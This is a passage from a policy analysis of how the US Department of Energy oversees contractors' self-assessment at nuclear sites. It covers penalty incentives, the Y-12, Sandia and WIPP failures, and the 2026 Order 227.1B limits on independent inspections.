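Some contractors instead rank problems too high. One field office thought its contractor had done this and carried out unnecessary analysis. Cost reimbursement might help explain this, since the contractor may not have paid for the analysis itself, or its staff may have been cautious. The model is therefore a poor guide to how often contractors choose the wrong rank, but it is more useful for showing how fewer checks or tighter deadlines could change their incentives.

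### Lower penalties for reporting violations

DOE's nuclear safety enforcement rules, known as Part 820, give contractors a reason to report violations. The starting penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and DOE can cut it by up to half if the contractor finds and promptly reports the violation. As of July 2026, the maximum civil penalty was $262,614 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), the government's online text of the rules.

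| Severity level | Starting penalty per day | After the full reduction for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| I (most serious) | $262,614 | $131,307 |
| II | $131,307 | $65,654 |
| III | $26,261 | $13,131 |

DOE can also raise or lower the penalty by up to half the starting amount, depending on how quickly and thoroughly the contractor corrects the problem. A contractor that earns both reductions in full pays no penalty.

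The reduction for reporting would be a weak incentive by itself. For a one-day Level II violation, a contractor that reports would pay $65,654 for certain, while one that stays silent would risk $131,307. Staying silent would cost less on average if the chance of detection were below 50%.

The reduction for correcting the problem encourages contractors to report, and so does a rule about delay. If a contractor knew or should have known about a violation and failed to report and correct it, DOE may treat each day as a separate violation. After ten days, the starting penalty for a Level II violation could reach about $1.3 million. Staying silent would then cost less than reporting only if the chance of detection were below 5%. However, the penalty policy is guidance, and DOE can set higher or lower penalties.

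The rules also forbid contractors from concealing information about a violation, and people who knowingly and willfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal charges.

Contractors can report their more significant violations through DOE's voluntary Noncompliance Tracking System. For lesser ones, an entry in the contractor's own system counts as self-reporting if DOE has access to the system and the entry identifies the problem as a violation. Many of the noncompliances that the 2024 study found labeled as suggestions or lessons learned would probably not qualify. A contractor can also lose credit for self-reporting if DOE finds that it seriously misdescribed the problem and its importance, which is another reason not to rank problems too low.

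Nonprofit operators have less to lose because, under contracts signed since August 8, 2005, their total nuclear safety penalties cannot exceed the fees DOE paid them in the fiscal year of the violation. This cap matters for the research laboratories because universities and other nonprofits run many of them for small fees.

### The overdue crane

Mid-America Conversion Services runs plants in Ohio and Kentucky that process depleted uranium hexafluoride, a byproduct of uranium enrichment. Workers at the Ohio plant used a crane after its inspection was due. The company discovered this the next day and asked DOE for a lower penalty because it had found and corrected the violation promptly.

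DOE refused to give credit for either. Its *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) called the overdue crane a symptom of wider failures that the company had missed. Workers had received orders they could not carry out without violating procedures. Nobody had questioned the inadequate pre-job briefing, and two checklists went unused because people assumed someone had already completed them. The company's quarterly trend analysis had not identified the pattern.

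The company argued that this was an isolated human error that harmed nobody. It wanted DOE to withdraw the Level II violation or lower it to Level III, which would have cut the starting penalty by 80%. DOE replied that a whole team, including managers, had failed and that a Level II violation does not require actual harm.

This is a sensible way to encourage contractors to look for causes. It follows a principle in the eCFR text that contractors should usually get no credit for reporting violations that an event revealed if they could have found them earlier. But it makes the reward for reporting less certain, because a contractor may not know how many deeper problems DOE will find. Contractors may also wait a long time to learn whether reporting helped. In this case, the final notice came in January 2026, nearly two years after the preliminary notice in February 2024.

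### Losing fee after an accident

DOE enforces worker safety under a separate set of rules, known as Part 851. Violations can lead to a civil penalty or a loss of fee.

In March 2023 a subcontractor's employee at the company's Kentucky plant spilled adhesive inside a tank. The adhesive was about 85% toluene, a solvent whose vapor can kill. The ventilation had lost power, and the worker did not have the required respiratory protection. After an alarm sounded, a colleague noticed that the worker was unsteady and unresponsive. The worker was rescued and later returned to work. DOE considered the event a near miss to a fatality.

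DOE's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2025) cited two violations at the highest severity level. It proposed no civil penalty because DOE had already withheld $402,570 of the company's fiscal 2023 fee for safety failings that included the accident. In nuclear safety cases, however, DOE considers fees and penalties separately, so a contractor could lose part of its fee and also pay a penalty.

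The company had finished its own analysis of the accident within 15 days, and DOE agreed with the findings. DOE did not explain how it calculated the $402,570, so it is unclear whether finishing promptly saved the company any money.

More recently, DOE withheld $203,270.48 in fiscal 2025 fees from Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, which runs the Savannah River Site, for safety failings that included an accident in which a worker lost a thumb. NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026) cited the company in August for one violation at the highest severity level.

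A contractor's response can also reduce a worker safety penalty. After a worker was seriously injured at an Oak Ridge National Laboratory construction site in July 2023, DOE (2025) proposed a $59,000 penalty for the company Engert. DOE said the amount took account of Engert's timely and comprehensive corrections.

These cases give contractors a clear reason to prevent injuries, but a weaker reason to report a near miss that DOE would not otherwise have noticed.

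### Employees who speak up

Employee reports make DOE more likely to detect hidden problems, without requiring more federal inspectors. DOE therefore forbids contractors to retaliate against employees for disclosing safety problems. It can treat retaliation that concerns nuclear safety as a nuclear safety violation.

In November 2017 DOE proposed a $320,000 penalty against Savannah River Nuclear Solutions for taking action in 2015 against an employee who reported a workplace safety and health concern, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Savannah River Contractor Fined $320K For Penalizing Worker Who Reported Safety Incident* (2017).

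Retaliation cases can be slow. Under Part 820, DOE's enforcement office must wait 180 days after the alleged retaliation before it investigates. It must also suspend its work while another agency or a court considers the same complaint. The suspension avoids conflicting decisions, but a penalty two years later may not reassure an employee who is worried about losing their job soon.

Under the University of California's contract for Berkeley Lab, DOE will not reimburse the cost of using or enforcing nondisclosure agreements unless they state that employees keep their legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

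## What investigators found that self-assessment had missed

Fees and penalties can influence what a contractor chooses to report, but investigators have also found failings that contractors never noticed, or recorded but did not correct. The best-known case is the July 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

### The repair backlog at Y-12

Y-12 had long been known as one of the most secure sites in the country, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. On July 28, 2012, three trespassers reached and defaced the building where the plant stores highly enriched uranium. Agents from DOE's Office of Inspector General arrested them. The office opened an inquiry within days and published its results a month later in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

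Since at least 2010, the contractor's reports and NNSA's oversight had both indicated that the plant's security systems worked as intended. These judgments drew largely on the same source, because NNSA based its high security ratings on the field office's quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

The plant had a growing backlog of broken and degraded security equipment. Contractor and federal officials both received a daily list of it, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures. For example, one broken camera may matter little unless a second camera covering the same ground is also broken.

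The plant had also ranked the equipment badly. It classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas classed its cameras as critical. DOE required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no deadline. A senior contractor official first told the inspectors that Y-12 had to repair critical items within five to ten days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal. One important camera had been out of service for about six months. Routine tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal, so they could miss other faults.

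The contractor had recorded most of these faults, so the main failure was in issues management. More inspections would mostly have added entries to a list that people were already failing to act on.

The backlog arose partly because the maintenance staff also had to install an $85 million security upgrade, and the plant had not hired more people. One contractor managed the security equipment while another supplied the guards. The guard contractor raised many concerns about the upgrade, and a working group from both companies judged a number of them significant for security. The project manager put off many of these as "enhancements" and could not tell the inspectors exactly how many the project had addressed.

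### What federal staff thought they could do

When inspectors asked federal officials at Y-12 why they had not acted on the backlog, the officials said that under the contractor assurance system they "could no longer intervene". They believed they could not press for a repair as long as the contractor had identified the fault and arranged a temporary substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One recalled being instructed to evaluate only whether the mission got done, not how the contractors did their work. Another said that temporary substitutes could become permanent because of cost and risk considerations.

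NNSA's written policy did not require this, because it kept high-risk work such as security under direct federal checks. The officials may have misread the policy, or someone may have explained it to them badly. They also had a reason to blame the policy rather than themselves. The inquiry's account appears to come from only two officials, although NNSA later acknowledged that people had misunderstood the approach.

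An outside review had not warned of problems either. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, DOE's headquarters Office of Health, Safety and Security concluded that the plant's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The inspectors did not dispute this but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system.

Officials reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in. The site repaired most of its critical equipment, although one repaired camera failed again within days. NNSA put the guards under the plant's main contractor and ordered that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. The plant's general manager and the leaders of the guard force lost their positions, according to Security Magazine's *Audit finds multiple security lapses at Y-12 nuclear facility*.

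NNSA agreed to all eight of the Inspector General's recommendations. The two that dealt directly with assurance were that NNSA should check whether the information from contractors was accurate and complete, and clarify what authority its field office had. NNSA also began reconsidering who should approve temporary substitutes for broken equipment, since Pantex already required federal approval.

The equipment took longer to fix. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog POGO, describes a later Inspector General report on more than $50 million of upgrades. Project managers and outside experts had concluded that the new system needed extensive reengineering.

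### A test with the answers attached

After the break-in, DOE inspectors planned to give the Y-12 guards a written test. On August 29, the day before the test, a copy turned up in a patrol vehicle belonging to the guard contractor, WSI Oak Ridge. The questions and answers had already reached many of its employees, including security police officers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators found no evidence that the company had tried to cheat, but they doubted the credibility of contractor staff who testified that nobody had intended to.

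The leak may have begun with an email that, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, asked for comments on whether the test questions suited Y-12 but gave no detailed instructions for keeping the test secret. The inspectors again saw signs of problems in how NNSA ran its contractor governance system.

Similar problems occurred before NNSA adopted its governance policy. In 2004 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios from a performance test. In 2005 it found that guards on the Oak Ridge Reservation, which includes Y-12, spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than planned. Formal reports listed the planned hours as actual hours, and some guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received.

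Self-assessments often depend on records like these. A manager who checks whether every guard has a signed training sheet could honestly but wrongly report full compliance.

### The audit of NNSA's governance system

The Inspector General had begun a broader audit of NNSA's assurance systems in January 2011, 18 months before the break-in. Auditors worked at NNSA headquarters, Sandia, Los Alamos and the Nevada National Security Site, and later added the evidence from Y-12. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013) concludes that NNSA and its contractors still lacked fully functional and effective systems after at least five years of effort.

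Los Alamos had not developed its contractor assurance system far enough for NNSA to affirm that it worked. The auditors found no material problems in Nevada. They thought the systems at Y-12 and Sandia needed improvement, although a headquarters official had described both as "highly performing".

Part of the explanation is that field staff knew about problems that did not reach senior managers. Local officials described their role as "eyes on, hands off". A task force that NNSA's Administrator set up after the break-in similarly found that NNSA relied overwhelmingly on federal staff reading the contractor's data instead of testing performance.

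When NNSA affirmed the Y-12 system in June 2011, its reviewers suggested that the contractor do more to check whether managers used lessons from operations to make improvements. The auditors thought following this advice might have reduced the backlog. That seems generous to the reviewers, because the advice was general and the auditors did not mention security equipment when describing it.

The auditors also found that NNSA had not decided how an assurance system's metrics should affect the contractor's fee. At one site, several of these metrics corresponded to a single measure in the fee plan, but nobody had defined how to combine them. NNSA also had no formal long-term schedule for getting the systems working. Officials had hoped to have working systems at every site by the end of fiscal 2013, but by December 2012 one official expected this to take until 2014.

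The audit ended with five suggestions for NNSA:

- Clarify the roles of contractors, field offices and headquarters.
- Improve communication between the sites and senior managers.
- Require effective self-assessments.
- Set long-term dates for completing the new management processes.
- Explain how assurance metrics relate to the measures that determine fees.

NNSA generally agreed and said it would take up the suggestions as it revised its processes. It had already decided to overhaul its governance policy. The suggestion about self-assessments was probably the least useful, since DOE's rules already required contractors to make them rigorous and credible, and Sandia's experience shows why that requirement was not enough.

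### Sandia's 240 self-assessments

A Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Sandia National Laboratories, which had nearly 8,500 employees in 2012. In June 2010, auditors from the DOE Office of Inspector General began checking whether the laboratory had fully adopted integrated safety management. They quickly learned that DOE had been finding similar weaknesses there since 1997, so they asked instead why the corrections had not worked. In *Integrated Safety Management at Sandia National Laboratories* (2012), they concluded that the corrections had failed partly because the managers in charge of hazardous work were poor at assessing it.

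These managers had carried out 240 self-assessments of safety management since 2006, and in only three had they found a problem significant enough to need a formal correction plan.

In 2010 Sandia's own central safety group assessed 23 organizations within the laboratory and found 46 weaknesses. Seven months earlier, the managers of those organizations had found two. A few of the weaknesses may have been new, and the group may have counted more generously, but neither is likely to explain a 23-fold difference. The group also reported that 61% of the organizations it assessed had not identified and controlled their hazards as Sandia required.

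The managers and the safety group used very different tools to assess hazard analysis. The managers' checklist had a single question, about whether their procedures dealt with hazards effectively and whether staff followed them, with no criteria for answering it. A manager could sincerely answer "yes" without leaving the office. The safety group had seven criteria and several ways to test them, such as interviewing the people who planned the work and watching the work itself.

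After DOE criticized Sandia's self-assessments in 2008, the laboratory created three online courses on how to improve them but did not make the courses compulsory. Only 45 of at least 250 managers had taken the training.

Managers also faced few consequences if their self-assessments found no problems. The auditors looked at performance evaluations for ten managers whose organizations had known safety weaknesses. Eight of the evaluations did not address problems in correcting those weaknesses. One of these managers ran an organization that did hazardous work and had 11 weaknesses.

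A draft internal report at Sandia in 2010 named poor self-assessment as a primary reason for the safety difficulties, but Sandia removed the finding. An official explained that the managers' assessments were outside the safety group's remit.

Many of Sandia's corrections had changed documents instead of behavior. When DOE found that workers were inspecting ladders inadequately and did not know the safety rules, Sandia clarified its manual but did nothing about how the workers performed. In 2010, several workers may have been exposed to beryllium, a toxic metal, and in 2011 one of two lithium accidents injured a worker. Sandia investigated the beryllium event and found that managers' self-assessments had not been rigorous enough to reveal weaknesses.

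NNSA did not help much, as its field office judged worker safety mostly by past injuries, which are a poor guide to future accidents. In 2010, the year Sandia's safety group found the 46 weaknesses, NNSA introduced a systems-based approach for the laboratory's nonnuclear and medium-risk work. The auditors warned that this approach depended on reliable information from an assurance system that had trouble finding safety problems.

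They made five recommendations, including compulsory training for people who carry out self-assessments and clearer accountability for managers. NNSA generally agreed. It had already begun monitoring how well managers and safety officials worked together, and Sandia had started quarterly reviews by senior executives. Concerns persisted into 2013, when the heads of the laboratory and the field office commissioned another review of safety management. A joint team led the review, and NNSA (2013) issued the team's report that February.

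The Sandia case weakens one of the main arguments for relying on contractors, that people close to the work know its hazards best. Here the managers closest to the work found the least. But self-assessment did not fail completely, because the central safety group also belonged to the contractor. Self-assessment worked much better when trained people assessed someone else's organization using detailed questions.

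### The fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work in a salt formation 2,150 feet below the New Mexico desert. It belongs to DOE's cleanup program and is not a research laboratory. Nuclear Waste Partnership, a company owned by several engineering firms, had run it since October 2012.

On February 5, 2014, a 29-year-old salt-hauling truck caught fire underground, probably because fuel or hydraulic fluid touched a hot catalytic converter. All 86 workers got out. Six went to the hospital with smoke inhalation, and medical staff treated seven more at the site, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014).

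An investigation board traced the fire to a failure to recognize and reduce the hazard. Combustible material had built up on the truck, and its automatic fire suppression system had been deliberately deactivated. According to a 2015 U.S. Department of Energy presentation, the board found that contributing causes included "oversight at all levels" and poor follow-up on repeated deficiencies.

The board was less independent than an outside regulator would be. A senior official in the cleanup program appointed its members, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Underground Salt Haul Truck Fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014). The same official appointed the board for the accident nine days later, and that board still sharply criticized its own headquarters.

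### The radiological release

Late on February 14, an underground air monitor detected radioactivity. The ventilation system switched to filtered exhaust, but some contaminated air leaked around the filters and escaped. Nobody was underground. Tests later found low levels of internal contamination in 21 workers, and the release stayed below the limits for workers and the public.

The accident board could not enter the mine, so it did not know what had broken open a waste container. But it could investigate why radioactive material had reached the surface, and it concluded in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) that the unfiltered release was preventable.

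On paper, the contractor had a respectable assurance system. Its description covered DOE's requirements, and it had trend reports, databases of lessons learned and a board of senior managers to review corrections. The contractor put a lot of effort into checking, but most of it went into the quality of waste handling and compliance with the site's permit. The investigation board found that managers' assessments of their own groups focused mainly on cost and schedule.

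The system had not identified the warning signs, some of which were easy to see:

- In a spot check by the board, 12 of 40 mine phones did not work.
- More than 30 emergency lights in the building where workers handled waste had been out of order for as long as two years.
- The control room had more than ten red tags marking problems with critical safety equipment, some of them seven months old.
- Emergency drills had not revealed faults in the emergency response program, such as problems with the public address system.
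- The contractor had not applied lessons from earlier underground vehicle fires before the truck caught fire.

People had also become used to broken equipment. About ten years earlier, the automatic control for part of the ventilation system had started to fail, and operators had been opening a damper by hand ever since. On the night of the accident, a supervisor happened to be near the fan and opened the damper promptly. The dampers meant to stop air from bypassing the filters had a known design leak, but nobody had measured how much they leaked in practice.

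Several parts of the assurance system had failed. Quality assurance staff did most of the checking, instead of specialists in subjects such as radiation protection. Outside reviewers had repeatedly found weaknesses in areas such as emergency management and work planning, but the contractor had not corrected them well enough to keep them from recurring. A 2012 survey had also found that employees were reluctant to report problems to management. Some of these failings began before Nuclear Waste Partnership took over, so not all of them were its fault.

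The U.S. Department of Energy board was about as critical of the federal side as it was of the contractor. The Carlsbad Field Office did not have enough qualified staff, and it had missed weaknesses in the same areas as the contractor. One document had dropped 15 of 22 possible accidents from its analysis without a clear justification. A roof fall had been removed by mistake, and the field office approved the document without noticing. Headquarters had neither made the field office correct repeated problems nor given it adequate resources.

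Workers sealed the two leaking dampers with foam in March 2014. The board called for broader changes, including a fully integrated assurance system, self-assessments by qualified specialists, and field office checks that the system met DOE's requirements. The Office of Enterprise Assessments examined the assurance system and the field office's oversight again in *Assessment of Work Planning and Control at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2016). In 2022, the Safety Board's staff still found gaps in the field office's reviews of the system.

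### The container came from Los Alamos

The waste container that caused the release came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. New Mexico fined the laboratory's operator for its part in shipping the container with the wrong label (Matlock, 2015, *Report blasts oversight of nuke lab contractors*). WIPP's failings help explain why the contamination escaped, but a better assurance system there would not necessarily have caught a packing mistake at another site.

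A second failure occurred at Los Alamos. GAO testified in June 2015 that, according to the accident board, the NNSA field office overseeing waste packaging there had relied too much on information from the contractor's assurance system instead of doing its own assessments. An NNSA review had concluded in 2011 that the system was still maturing, and the Inspector General had published a similar judgment in February 2013, a year before the accident.

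The case shows that a failure of self-assessment at one site can harm another. The leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one from each party, called the new approach to oversight "not ready for prime time" and blamed it for the events at both Y-12 and WIPP. The evidence supports their view that the department relied on self-assessment too early, but it does not show that more federal inspection would have prevented either event. At WIPP, federal reviewers also missed serious problems that were visible to them.

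### When laboratories found the problems themselves

Some Inspector General reports describe laboratories that found their problems but had trouble dealing with them. Sandia has a team that looks for what it calls "nuclear safety soft spots", or places where a weapon falls short of an ideal safety design. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report* recounts a 2008 finding that Sandia's assessors had identified 23 high-priority issues for which the laboratory had no plan or an incomplete one. By 2016 Sandia had developed a process for tracking soft spots but had not fully implemented it. Its information was not always up to date for every weapon system, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia Needs Better Tracking of Nuclear Safety Design Issues* (2016).

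These assessors were much better at finding problems than the managers with the one-question checklist, but the laboratory still needed someone with the authority and money to fix the designs.

Lawrence Livermore told DOE that it had completed a number of actions to improve its protection against beryllium. In June 2011 the Inspector General found that the laboratory had not done everything needed to resolve the weaknesses. Both the laboratory and the field office had procedures for verifying corrections, but neither procedure ensured that the work was complete.

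More encouraging evidence comes from Nevada and from the Inspector General's 2022 review of the highest-ranked problems at Los Alamos, although neither result proves that the whole system worked. The Inspector General explained very little about why Nevada did well. Auditors usually describe failures in much more detail than successes, which makes the successes harder to copy.

### How often does self-assessment fail?

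These cases are good evidence of how self-assessment can fail, but they cannot show how often it does. Investigators usually arrive because something has gone wrong. If a contractor notices a bad valve and replaces it before it leaks, there is no accident and probably no inquiry.

Suppose two sites each have 100 serious problems, and one contractor finds and fixes 99 of them while the other fixes 60. If either site has an accident, the cause will probably be a problem that the contractor missed or left uncorrected. Investigators will then conclude that self-assessment failed, and their reports may look much the same, even though the second site had 40 times as many problems left. Accident rates would distinguish the sites better, but serious accidents are rare, and some sites do more dangerous work than others.

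Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After the Y-12 break-in, inspectors knew which broken equipment had mattered. Officials reading the daily list of failures beforehand didn't know this, though they could still have asked what the combined effect was. The phones at WIPP are a fairer test of self-assessment, because anyone could have checked one for a dial tone before the accident.

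The governance audit has less of this problem because it began before the Y-12 break-in, and it found one site without material problems. But four sites are too few to give a useful failure rate, and the auditors added Y-12 after something had gone wrong there. Sandia's comparison of 23 organizations is better still because the safety group and the managers examined the same organizations. It covers only one laboratory, though, and the auditors chose to focus on Sandia's repeated safety problems after learning how long they had lasted.

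The 2024 Enterprise Assessments study is a better guide to frequency because it did not start from accidents. It covered only recorded problems, however, so a study like it could have detected Y-12's neglected repairs but not the hazards Sandia's managers never recorded.

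## Independent oversight inside and outside the department

Four bodies can examine a contractor's work without being responsible for completing it: the Office of Enterprise Assessments, DOE's Inspector General, GAO and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. None of them can order a contractor to stop a job. Only a finding by Enterprise Assessments obliges the contractor to correct a problem, and in August 2026 DOE restricted what that office may examine.

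### Enterprise Assessments

Secretary Ernest Moniz established the office in May 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Revise DOE O 227.1, Independent Oversight Program*. It took over inspections from the Office of Health, Safety and Security, which had given the alarm system at Y-12 a good report two months before the break-in.

Its inspectors can ask for access to sites, staff and documents, and DOE managers and contractors must provide it. Most visits come with advance notice. The main exceptions are tests that depend on surprise, such as simulated cyberattacks, though a few trusted people in the responsible DOE offices still know about them beforehand.

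A "finding" is a problem serious enough to need senior managers' attention. The contractor must plan a correction for each finding and track it to completion. If inspectors find an imminent danger, they must tell the responsible DOE manager as soon as possible and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. That manager, not the inspectors, must reduce the risk.

The office has no fixed schedule for safety inspections and gives priority to the greatest risks. In fiscal 2015 it completed 36 nuclear safety assessments at 15 sites, but only six worker safety assessments at three sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *EA's FY15 Overview Outlines DOE Security Performance Strengths, Weaknesses* (2016). Most DOE sites had no worker safety assessment from the office that year. These figures are old, but they give a sense of scale.

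### Why DOE calls the office independent

DOE calls the office independent because it neither manages the work nor writes the policies it checks. Its director has no cleanup deadlines to meet, which is a real advantage over a field office. But the director reports to the Secretary, who heads the line management that the office evaluates.

DOE's definition of independent oversight does not cover oversight by a support organization that reports directly to line management. Read literally, the definition could exclude Enterprise Assessments, but DOE presumably meant lower-level offices, such as a program office's own quality assurance staff.

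DOE can also move the office at its own discretion. In November 2025 it put Enterprise Assessments under the Office of Management, along with the project management office and most contracting officers outside NNSA, according to its *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025). In January 2026 DOE amended its oversight order to reflect the move. It deleted the sentence calling Enterprise Assessments an independent office and let the head of the Office of Management, instead of the Secretary, assign it extra subjects. The August 2026 order reversed both changes.

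### The Inspector General and GAO

The Inspector General also works inside DOE but has more legal protection. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the Secretary has general supervision of the office but cannot stop it from carrying out an audit. The office has a right to DOE's records, can subpoena documents from contractors and reports to Congress twice a year. However, the President can remove an Inspector General, and DOE had only an acting one in November 2026.

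The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General cannot force DOE to accept its recommendations, and it has to cover the whole department, including fraud and computer security. It issued 27 audit and inspection reports between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one a week, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

GAO is further removed from the department because it belongs to Congress, so a Secretary of Energy cannot reorganize it. Its head serves a 15-year term. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue to get them. Most of its work begins with a law or a request from Congress, so it may study a subject closely and then not return to it for years. GAO published its audit of cleanup contractors' assurance systems in August 2026, when the latest effectiveness declarations it examined were about four years old.

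GAO can only recommend changes, and agencies may be slow to make them, as NNSA was after GAO's 2015 study of assurance systems.

### The Safety Board's shrinking access

The Safety Board keeps resident inspectors at some defense nuclear sites, so it can monitor them more continuously. Congress created the board in 1988 after revelations of unsafe operations across the weapons complex, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The board is part of the executive branch but not part of DOE. It can send the Secretary formal recommendations, which the Secretary must answer but may reject.

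The resident inspectors are particularly useful when DOE's own staff are absent. During the government shutdown in fiscal 2026, some NNSA contractors continued significant work with little daily federal observation, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026). The board classes its resident inspectors as staff who keep working through a shutdown.

By law, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board must tell Congress every six months which of its written requests for information the Secretary of Energy has denied. In July 2025 it had none to report (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). In January 2026 it again reported no formal denials but raised concerns about slow responses (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The board later told the Secretary that, by late April, DOE had provided only one of the five items in the January report (Defense Nuclear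 Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

The next report described a much worse situation. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that DOE had explicitly denied eight requests in the first half of 2026, and that some of these denials took away access the board's staff had long had. As a result, the board could not evaluate the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant from stray current. It also did not receive many of the safety directives DOE was revising, although it had been able to comment on drafts during the 2010 reform. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attributed some of the denials to a memorandum that senior DOE leaders issued on March 10.

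DOE also restricted the board's access with an order in 2018, and Congress eventually intervened. The Los Alamos Study Group reports that the board's staff consider the 2026 denials worse.

In the summer of 2026 the board also had only one member, Patricia Lee, instead of five. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaigning website nuclear-news, reports that the board cannot issue formal recommendations because it lacks a quorum. The post blames both Democratic and Republican administrations for the empty seats. The board can still write letters, as it did in April and July, but it has lost its strongest way of making the Secretary respond.

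### Order 227.1B

DOE approved its new order on independent oversight, Order 227.1B, on August 5, 2026, eight days before it announced the wider directives initiative. Under the order, Enterprise Assessments now "shall not duplicate any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". It also may not assess a topic that DOE or the contractor has assessed at the site in the previous 12 months or plans to assess in the next 12.

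Before approving an appraisal, DOE's term for one of these inspections, the office must document which existing reviews it has considered. If the planned appraisal overlaps with those reviews, the office must limit it to "material concerns" about whether they were adequate. DOE lists contractors' own assessments alongside reviews by GAO, the Inspector General, the Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a contractor's self-assessment counts as existing coverage in much the same way as an outside review.

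According to its text, the order replaces the original Order 227.1 from August 2011. But DOE had already replaced Order 227.1 with Order 227.1A in December 2015, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE O 227.1, Independent Oversight Program* (2011) shows. The reference is probably left over from Order 227.1A, which has the same line.

The limits on duplicating contractors' work are new, appearing in neither DOE's April 2011 draft of the original order nor the 2015 version. Both texts directed inspectors to coordinate their visits with DOE managers and avoid duplicating Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections at licensed facilities, but neither directed them to avoid a subject because the contractor had assessed it. The 2015 order also gave inspectors more power to check whether the problems they found had been fixed.

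| Subject | Order 227.1A (2015) | Order 227.1B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own assessments | No limit on examining the same subject | No duplication, with overlapping work limited to material concerns |
| Following up on findings | The office must check selected corrections and confirm closure | No such duty |
| Reviewing plans for corrections | When the office's director chooses or a DOE manager asks | Only when a DOE manager asks |
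| Information DOE managers must supply about corrections | Any earlier appraisal | Only major vulnerabilities and imminent dangers |
| Managers' report after an imminent danger | Within 10 working days, to the program office's head and Enterprise Assessments | Within 5 working days, to the program office's head |
| Security tests above the baseline threat | Expressly allowed after coordination | Mentioned, but without express permission |

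The shorter deadline after an imminent danger is an improvement, but the loss of follow-up is worrying because the 2024 study of nine contractors found that most corrections fixed the immediate fault but not its cause. The director must still tell the program office when a finding has not been resolved effectively or on time, which is harder to know without checking. However, contractors must still provide information about corrections if DOE requests it for an appraisal.

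The rules may differ at Idaho National Laboratory. In August 2025 DOE issued a separate version of the order to apply in place of Order 227.1A at facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy. That version keeps the follow-up duty and does not ban duplication of contractors' work. The 2026 order applies to all parts of the department and does not mention the separate version, so it is unclear which one now applies to those facilities.

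### A bad assessment under the new rule

DOE says the ban is meant to avoid wasting money and effort. This is reasonable, since every inspection also takes up the time of the people who run the site. If Enterprise Assessments repeats a sound review of crane safety, it has less time for a fire protection program that nobody has examined in years. The order contains no estimate of how much duplication there was or what it cost.

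The main objection is that the department's oversight now depends on the contractor's self-assessment. Suppose a laboratory contractor reviews how its electricians cut off the power before repairing machines. Its reviewer reads 30 completed permits, finds a signature on each and reports no problems. But the electricians sign the permits at the start of their shift, before they have switched anything off. The reviewer did not watch any of the jobs, so missed this.

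Enterprise Assessments plans to visit in September. Under the 2015 order, its inspectors could watch ten repairs and would probably notice the problem quickly. Under the 2026 order, they must start from the March review, which is less than 12 months old. A careful inspector would probably argue that a review without any observation of the work raises a material concern. But if the contractor reports only that the reviewer "verified compliance for 30 jobs", the inspectors may have no specific reason to doubt it.

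A good review and a bad one can look the same on paper. Skipping the September visit would have saved everyone some work if the reviewer had competently watched all 30 jobs, but the paperwork might not show whether that had happened. Sandia's managers had missed most of the weaknesses that the laboratory's own safety group found seven months later. If federal inspectors had arrived when the safety group did, they would have been within the 12-month limit.

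The limit can also last indefinitely. If a contractor assesses a subject every two years, any date is within 12 months of the last assessment or the next one. With assessments every three years, Enterprise Assessments has one year in three free of the limit. The order does not specify what happens if the contractor postpones a planned assessment after the federal inspectors have cancelled theirs.

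Suppose a contractor's assessments miss 20 out of 100 serious problems, and federal inspectors would find 80% of those 20 if they reexamined everything. Only four problems would remain undetected, but the inspectors have never had enough people to do that. If they reexamined a tenth of the work, they would find one or two of the 20. Without any inspections, DOE would miss those one or two problems and, more importantly, would not learn that the contractor misses a fifth of its serious problems. It might then reduce its other oversight because it trusted the contractor's reports.

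The order also still requires Enterprise Assessments to evaluate contractor assurance systems, which is hard to do well without repeating some of the contractor's work. The 2024 study, for instance, depended on reexamining problems that contractors had already ranked and corrected. A strict reading of the new order would forbid this as duplication, while a looser reading would require it.

The looser reading is more plausible, because assurance systems cover most of what contractors do and a strict ban would leave the office with little to inspect. Still, a DOE manager who wants to avoid an inspection now has a better argument. If the two sides cannot agree on the schedule, the dispute can go to the Deputy Secretary, James Danly, who signed the order.

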